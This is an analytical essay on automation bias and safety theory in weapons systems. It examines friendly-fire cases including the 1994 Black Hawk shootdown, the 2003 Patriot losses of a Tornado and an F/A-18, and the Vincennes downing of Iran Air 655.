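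This kind of copying is a form of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that this bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Adding more officers helps little. If several officers checked each track in turn and each copied the label 60 percent of the time, only a group of six or more would spare more friendly aircraft than one officer who judged independently. Even that number assumes that each officer decides separately whether to copy, but the sixth would probably trust the first five.

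Some evidence from war suggests that better checks can work. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures to reduce the risk to civilians. For example, planners used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like, which gave them evidence they could not get from a single suspicious picture. According to CNA (2018), the available data suggest that the changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. But much else was changing in that war, so the data cannot isolate the effect of any one procedure.

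A base can easily add an independent check to its manual, but keeping the check independent for years is harder. Researchers who study dangerous organisations disagree about how far this is possible.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and may not immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, before operators have much time to stop it.

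The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells from Perrow's account. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so their water could not reach the reactor. A repair tag for another system covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

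Each of these faults was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. The repair tag also illustrates Perrow's point that precautions add complexity and can cause new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a clearer case from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Similarly, if every shot at the air base required a call to the tower, those calls might block the channel while a helicopter pilot was trying to report a change of course.

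Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy adds complexity but reject Perrow's conclusion, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or separate its parts. Designers can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause. For example, a ship's owner can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

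If Perrow is right about complexity, the base should keep helicopters out of the gun's sector rather than require an extra approval, wherever the helicopters don't need that airspace. Keeping them out removes a whole set of interactions, while an extra approval adds a step that can go wrong.

### What Scharre expects of autonomous weapons

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He expects better testing and training to make failures rarer but not to eliminate them, so he also considers how much damage a weapon could do before somebody corrected it. That depends on its firepower, speed, range and ammunition, and on how quickly a person can intervene.

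He compares two weapons that attack radars. An operator fires the HARM missile at a known or likely target, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with the same fault could do even more damage, because it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

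A single software flaw can also affect many weapons at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered total computer failures when they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. Thousands of people, by contrast, are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment.

A weapon with a low error rate can still cause many accidents if it is used often enough. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft at each encounter. Over two million encounters, it would cause about 200 such accidents. This total assumes that nobody withdraws the weapon after the first few, and Scharre's main proposal is to make sure that somebody can. He compares a person who approves each engagement to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. The person may not prevent the first mistake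 but can stop the weapon from repeating it.

This is a more modest claim for human approval than the one in the calculation, where the officer's job was to catch the first error. An officer who often copies the software's judgment is bad at catching first errors but may still be good at stopping further ones, because a crashed friendly aircraft is hard to ignore. This benefit disappears if the gun engages ten aircraft before anyone learns what the first one was.

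### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied why some dangerous organisations seldom fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on the researchers' time aboard US aircraft carriers, where crews of mostly young sailors land jets on a short, moving deck.

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches one of four cables, each with its own braking engine, and sailors must set all four engines for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too high can pull out the jet's hook, and one that is too low can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, while up to a dozen people listen to the settings over the ship's communications and react to anything unusual. By April 1987, sailors on the carrier *Enterprise* had made about a million of these settings with no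 recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

Rochlin and colleagues attribute such results to constant training and to redundancy, including people who know one another's jobs well enough to notice mistakes. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must stop flight operations when they see a danger, and nobody punishes them if they are wrong. Written procedures play a smaller part than one might expect. The manuals prohibit actions that have caused accidents before, but they do not cover how to run the whole ship, which crews learn from one another at sea. By this reasoning, a manual alone gives a new gun crew only part of the procedure.

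The researchers also observed a carrier that cut its preparation by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". This supports the theory, but it is based on observers' judgment of a single ship rather than a count of accidents.

High-reliability researchers also stress reporting errors and near misses so that others can learn from them. Yet the Navy did not require reports of wrong engine settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody documented them. The carrier's record shows that very few errors got through all the checks, but not how many the checks caught.

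Dulac and colleagues doubt that aircraft carriers refute Perrow's theory. The original researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay a landing or divert an aircraft, so the system was not tightly coupled. Wartime orders may remove that slack. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, which did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. A good record on the flight deck therefore does not guarantee a good record in the room where officers control the ship's missiles.

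Good habits can also fail quickly. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, the reliability culture aboard the submarine *Greeneville* broke down within hours. A sonar operator and a flight control technician did not question their commanding officer, even though their jobs required them to.

The submarine service has one of the best safety records in the American military. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then started a programme called SUBSAFE, and in the next forty years it lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply such strict standards to every autonomous weapon across many forces and countries. SUBSAFE also governs design, materials, construction and testing, so its success is stronger evidence for careful engineering than for operating procedures.

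High-reliability theory predicts that units operating autonomous weapons will make fewer mistakes if they practise constantly, report errors and let junior people stop the weapon. Constant practice may be the hardest of these to provide. A carrier's crew makes 600 to 1,000 engine settings on a busy day, but the crew of a gun defending a base may wait years for a real attack, so exercises would have to supply nearly all of its experience.

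### Practical drift and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* calls it the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. No autonomous weapon was involved. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and several procedures were in place to prevent exactly this mistake.

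Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct the events in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots, who believed no friendly helicopters were there. The helicopter crews had also kept the radio frequency and identification code they used outside the zone.

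The lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow aircraft on radar and queried its identification equipment in two modes. The helicopters were using the wrong code in one mode. In the other, he got a friendly reply for about a second and then none, which investigators never fully explained. He reported the contact to the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling both flights. They first told him they saw nothing there. After a second call, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly, although he had been tracking the helicopters earlier.

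The lead pilot then flew past to identify the helicopters. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that made them resemble Iraq's Russian-built helicopters, and none of his training pictures showed Black Hawks with those tanks. He identified them as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The rules required him to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS and wait for approval. He did neither, and both pilots fired.

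An electronic check, a radar controller, a senior officer and visual checks by two pilots were supposed to protect the helicopters. But both pilots had the same false belief about who was in the zone, and the wingman replied after his leader had named the target. His reply was much like that of the officer in the calculation who accepts the software's label.

In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work. This causes no trouble while the units rarely depend on one another, but it becomes dangerous when they have to work together and each assumes the other still follows the written rules.

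Leveson and colleagues put more of the blame on the commanders. The operation's commander testified that he had been told the helicopters' use of the outside frequency was a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The written orders told F-15 pilots to switch to an ordinary radio mode when talking to several other types of aircraft, but did not list Black Hawks among them. Part of the problem was therefore that two sets of official arrangements were incompatible, more than that people had drifted away from the rules.

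Both explanations imply that a base should check its procedures against its neighbours' procedures as well as its own manual. Autonomous weapons add a difficulty, because the crew's habits may drift from the original rule while the software keeps applying it. If helicopter pilots stop changing their identification code at the fence, an experienced gunner may know this and hold fire, but a program that checks for the code required by the written procedure will treat them as hostile.

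### What would tell the theories apart

The Black Hawk shootdown cannot settle the argument, because every side can cite it as evidence. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, which fits Perrow's idea of many small failures combining. But the F-15 pilots had time for a second pass, so the system was less tightly coupled than his theory requires. High-reliability researchers could point out that helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier about fighters locking their radar onto them, and that nobody had fixed the radios.

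Perrow's general claim is also hard to refute, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run may not happen in any given decade. If a complex organisation stays safe, his supporters can also argue that it was less complex than it seemed. The theories are easier to test when they predict differences between units with the same weapon. If the high-reliability researchers are right, more training and error reporting should produce a lasting fall in accidents. If Perrow is right, accidents should depend more on the number of connected systems and the speed of events. Snook's theory implies that the gap between written and actual practice widens in quiet periods, and that accidents cluster when units that rarely work together have to do so. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both normal accident and high-reliability theory neglect how the military buys and designs software,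 so a fair comparison would also require all the units to use the same software version.

Accidents alone are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose 40 bases had the same gun and each averaged one friendly-fire accident every 20 years. Together they would have about six accidents in three years. Suppose the half with better training had two of the six and the other half had four. Even if training made no difference, six accidents would split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 69 percent of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that training had halved the risk. Near misses are more common, but a unit with good reporting habits records more of them and so looks more dangerous than a unit that hides them.

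Planting errors would be a better measure. Inspectors could disarm the gun, fly a friendly drone that the software is known to misidentify, and count how many crews catch the mistake. They could repeat the test after months of joint exercises and after uneventful months, and record which written steps the crews skip. The results would support the high-reliability view if the catch rate rose with practice and stayed high, and Snook's view if it fell as crews skipped more steps. Perrow's theory would be harder to test this way, because it predicts accidents from combinations of faults that inspectors would not think to plant.

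## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, an air defence system that can choose targets and fire at them by itself. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Investigators reconstructed both events, so the machine's errors can be partly separated from faults in the crews' rules and training.

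### How Patriot identifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where the crew watches the radar tracks. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software classifies each track by its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Kahn and colleagues describe separate settings for identification and firing.

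| Setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and follows the track | Labels it as friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track | Does not have to label it |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threats and ranks them | Orders each shot |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at any threat that meets set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

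*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic engagement mode to Safeguard, an older system the Army built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which covers lower and more crowded airspace where tracks are easier to confuse. The mode is also nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few ways to influence the software's choices once they have switched it on.

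When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. According to Hawley, the Army left the war overconfident in the system, then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

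### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly at the battery.

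The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on one in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. They launched, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The display was wrong because the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards Ali Al Salem matched them. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

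IFF should have corrected the error. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them.

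The battery was also poorly connected to other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* conflates this with Patriot firing by itself, but according to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile.

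Early reports put some of the blame on the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British investigators found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. They faulted the airspace planning, because the procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries stood and where their missiles could reach.

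US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, better discipline would not have saved the Tornado, because the procedures allowed the crew to fire.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. To allow this, Hawley writes, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

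On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala in central Iraq, on the way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's reconstruction:

1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters for air defence.
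2. The centre labelled the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending.
4. Each report made the crews and the centre more confident that all of them were seeing the same real missile.
5. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the jet and killed White.

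In Hawley's differing account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Near the expected intercept point, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew what they had hit.

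In a third version, from a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." The three versions differ on whether anyone intended to fire, but in all of them people accepted a false missile track.

Sources also disagree about blame. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report, says soldiers broke standard launch procedures but the published summary gave no details. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if habits learned in training had replaced the written steps. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. He considers this hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington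 Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

In a third incident, on 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at what he took for an enemy air defence system. The missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, the Associated Press reported. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and it had misidentified the F-16 as hostile.

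This mistake differs from the other two because the pilot was the one who fired. It should not be counted as a mistaken Patriot launch, although it began with the same sort of misidentification.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

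Those nine engagements took place over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each engagement. The Board estimated that the approximately 60 deployed Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even rare errors to cause shootdowns. By Hawley's count, two of the war's 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

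The Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, air defence systems did not share and match their tracks the way planners tended to assume, which could leave a battery "very much alone." Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which crews would have to trust the software, but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

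For that last problem, the Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It expected this to require changes to software and displays as well as training, not just a rewritten manual. An operator who has to judge a track needs a screen that shows the evidence for and against the software's label.

The U.S. Army (2004) also stressed how dense and complex the battlefield was. That helps explain the errors, but planners knew before the war that the coalition would fly a great many aircraft. Patriot's assigned role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, so the crews had no need to shoot at any. Both losses began when the system misclassified an aircraft or a false track near one.

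### Separating the causes

The table divides the causes by whether the remedy lies mainly in equipment or in rules, training and planning.

| Cause | Aircraft | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance made automatic engagement the default | F/A-18, in Hawley's account | Non-materiel |
| Doctrine and training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Both | Non-materiel |
| Drills covered generic threats and neglected false alarms | Tornado | Non-materiel |
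| Return routes ignored the positions of Patriot batteries | Tornado | Non-materiel |
| The battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Tornado | Non-materiel, though poor communications may have contributed |
| An order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire | F/A-18, in Hawley's account | Both, because the software linked the two |
| The system classed an aircraft or a false track as a missile | Both | Technical |
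| The aircraft's IFF failed without a cockpit warning | Tornado | Technical |
| Communications equipment had not arrived | Tornado | Technical, but using the battery without it was a decision |

Several causes are hard to classify as either technical or procedural. For example, the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were part of the software, but intelligence officers could have narrowed them to Iraq's weapons before the war without any new hardware.

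The default to automatic engagement probably mattered less in the Tornado shootdown than in the F/A-18 shootdown. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. They attribute that mistake to automation bias, which the Army's training had encouraged.

### Hawley's case for longer training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His question led to an Army Research Laboratory study in which Hawley took part.

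The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had warned in a working paper against over-reliance on automated air defence, but he had failed to persuade the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. An officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that in that paper he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley thinks that specialists in his field, though good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, are very weak at predicting when or how many.

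Hawley's main criticism is that training rewarded crews for carrying out fixed drills correctly. Once they could do so, the Army certified them to join the operational rotation. A soldier could pass without ever having to decide that the system was wrong. Hawley compares these crews to the software, which works well in familiar cases and fails in ambiguous ones.

Hawley wants training to last longer and to include hard cases that force trainees to question a track. For example, an instructor might show a crew twenty tracks that the system labels as anti-radiation missiles, although three are actually jets descending to land. The crew would have to find the three by comparing each track's speed, height and route with the day's flight plans. Hawley argues that such practice teaches operators when they can trust the system and when they must look more closely. He also wants soldiers to stay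 in these jobs longer, because the Army's normal personnel practices move them on before they become proficient.

Hawley himself gives a reason to doubt that training is enough. He writes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person must intervene are the hardest to reproduce. This is partly why he also wants engineers to test prototypes with expert operators early, while they can still change the design.

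The Tornado's navigator had set the IFF switches correctly, but the Patriot crew saw only a missile symbol and a failed query. Better training might have helped the crew recognise a jet on its way to land at a nearby base, but it would not have given them the wider radar picture. The British investigators listed training and communications as separate contributory factors and did not rank them.

Hawley supports his case with long experience and research on automation in other fields. He does not compare Patriot crews with longer and shorter training, so his account is better evidence that the old training was poor than that a particular new course would work.

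### What the Army changed

The first change, putting launchers on standby, had been in place for less than two weeks when the F/A-18 was shot down. If Hawley's account is right, this safeguard contributed to the accident. It added a step between detection and firing, but that step also allowed the system to fire by itself, and the tactical director apparently did not have this in mind when he gave the order.

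After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire in self-defence and required specific permission for each engagement. This strongly protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile can hit before a battery receives permission to fire, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

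The Army later added more oversight to its engagement decisions. It included situations like those of 2003 in its training and taught soldiers to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts that the system is not always right. But courses had not become much longer, and most of the new material had been added to the old curriculum.

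A later Army manual, which Brookings describes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-only rule therefore protects an aircraft only if the system recognises it as one. It would have covered neither the Tornado, which the system classed as an anti-radiation missile, nor the track that led to White's death, which was supposedly a ballistic missile.

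### Did the changes work?

In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced that lessons from Iraq had already improved Patriot. Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft during the rest of the war, but this cannot confirm the improvement, because they launched no more missiles and faced no more ballistic missiles. Chance could also explain part of the result. If shootdowns had continued at random at an average of one a week, the chance of none in the next two weeks would have been e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14 percent.

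More direct evidence from later tests is discouraging. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned to handle the specific cases added to their training better than to judge unfamiliar ones. However, he gives no figures, so the incidents may have become less frequent.

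Combat since then has not settled the question either. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, recalls a claim that a Patriot shot down one of the first F-16s delivered to Ukraine because units had not coordinated. Nobody has proved the claim, and even if it were true, an incident involving a Ukrainian crew would be weak evidence about American training.

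### What better procedure could have prevented

The easiest way to save the Tornado was probably an IFF check shortly after take-off. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF query and reply with a controller at that point. Ground staff had tested the equipment only before the engines started. If the fault was already present at take-off, as the lack of replies during the mission suggests, the new check would have revealed it hours before the aircraft came back. The crew could then have followed the procedures for flying without IFF, but the investigators found those instructions misleading, so they would have needed rewriting too.

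A battery with good communications could easily have loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the investigators counted their absence as a contributory factor. But the codes might not have saved this aircraft, because if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF equipment entirely, it could not have responded to either a Mode 1 or a Mode 4 query.

The safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended would have helped only if Patriot crews had been ordered to hold fire on tracks inside them until a second source confirmed the tracks as hostile. Without that order, a crew would still have seen what appeared to be a missile coming at them and would still have had the right to fire. The corridors would also have needed to avoid the batteries, so that a returning aircraft did not appear to be attacking one.

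Waiting might have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The British investigators believed that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the battery could have lost its radar and possibly some of its crew by waiting. The missile that the F-16 fired near Najaf, for example, damaged a radar. A commander who knew that Iraq posed little threat of this kind could reasonably have told an isolated battery to accept the risk.

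For the F/A-18, the right procedure depends on which account is correct. If the tactical director only wanted the launchers readied, either of two measures would have prevented the launch without new equipment. One is a rule to switch batteries out of automatic mode before readying any launcher. The other is to use separate, standard phrases for "prepare" and "fire" and have each battery's crew read back its mode before obeying.

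Clearer phrases would have made no difference if the centre deliberately ordered the launch. The officers needed evidence from something other than another Patriot radar, because the second battery's report was far less independent than it seemed. They could have asked Air Force controllers which aircraft were near Karbala, but the answer would have helped only if it came before a real missile would have landed. A crew procedure could at most have kept the officers from acting on the false track, since it could not have removed the interference that Hawley blames for it.

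## The Navy's Aegis shootdowns and the comparison with Patriot

The US Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, Aegis can identify threats and fire at them by itself, but the Navy has usually kept more people involved in those decisions than the Army has with Patriot. Even so, Aegis crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and one of the Navy's own fighters in 2024.

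### Doctrine as a computer setting

On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" can also mean a doctrine statement, an if-then rule that the crew stores in the ship's computer, which applies it to every track. Kahn and colleagues describe five types of doctrine statement and match them with Patriot's settings.

| Aegis doctrine | What the computer does | Nearest Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries the tracks in a chosen area | Automatic identification |
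| Identification | Labels a track by its location, speed, course and IFF reply | Automatic identification |
| Drop-Track | Removes tracks that look false, such as those from bad weather | Automatic identification |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and notifies the crew, who order each shot | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set conditions, unless a person halts it | Automatic engagement |

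The Navy's investigators listed the statements active on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* the day it shot down the airliner. One labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. If a captain put the same rule in a written order for sailors to apply, it would be an ordinary procedure. The computer applies the rule instantly and nobody has to remember it, but nobody uses judgment in applying it.

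The crew can change the numbers in a doctrine statement without an engineer, much as the crew at the air base could change its gun's firing threshold. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots. If a crew lowered the statement's minimum speed to 350 knots and its minimum altitude to 5,000 feet, the computer would start labelling unidentified airliners as enemies, with no change to its code. A doctrine statement therefore needs the same safeguards as the gun's threshold.

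### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which was also responsible for the ship's mission, so he was not an outsider. But he had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and which buttons many of the operators pressed.

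The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. By then his crew's reports differed from the recorded data in several ways.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A rapid descent, by 1,000 feet per mile |
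| IFF reply | Only Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre | A turn off its route into an attack |

The first public account also included the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

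The IFF error probably began because the operator had pointed his query at Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Mode II reply appeared only once, early in the flight, but the crew had entered the track as an F-14 and the label stayed. Only one officer questioned it, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial.

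The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed it climbing. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the most reasonable explanation was fatigue and stress combined with "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject or misread information that does not fit what they expect. The sailor was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and by the end he was shouting.

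The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Crews were also used to challenging military aircraft, although most of the traffic around them was commercial. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in a single week that July.

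Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking his own console. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. A check would have taken only seconds. At the airliner's speed, it would have lost about 1,000 feet in ten seconds in the reported dive, but the recorded times and altitudes imply that it climbed roughly 200 to 350 feet in that time.

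#### Rules and training on the ship

The crew's written rules made the mistake more likely. American forces in the Gulf had orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which covered Flight 655. The computer's stored rule for high, fast aircraft could not have applied, because the flight was far too low and slow. Crist ordered a correction to the written rule afterwards.

The crew also treated the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility, although it was poor evidence. Headquarters had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. The crew called on the civilian distress frequency too, but the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Each ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour, so the crew could not quickly call air traffic control.

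*Vincennes* had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that would normally have prepared it for that mission. In May its crew had practised against 17 attacking aircraft amid normal air traffic near the Philippines. But they told friends from enemies mainly by encrypted military IFF, which was no help in recognising an Iranian airliner. Fogarty still rated the ship's training as satisfactory.

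Rogers had also moved his best air defence officer to a seat near him for the Gulf, which left a less experienced officer as air warfare coordinator. Crist considered this a sound decision at the time, but concluded in hindsight that it had removed a second check on the reports.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and had not answered warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been "pivotal". If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report would probably not have saved the airliner, and the crew needed a better way to recognise civilian flights. Crowe recommended that senior officers confirm important reports as the captain nears a decision to fire, and that engineers look into showing on the large shared screens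 whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Those screens could not display altitude in real time.

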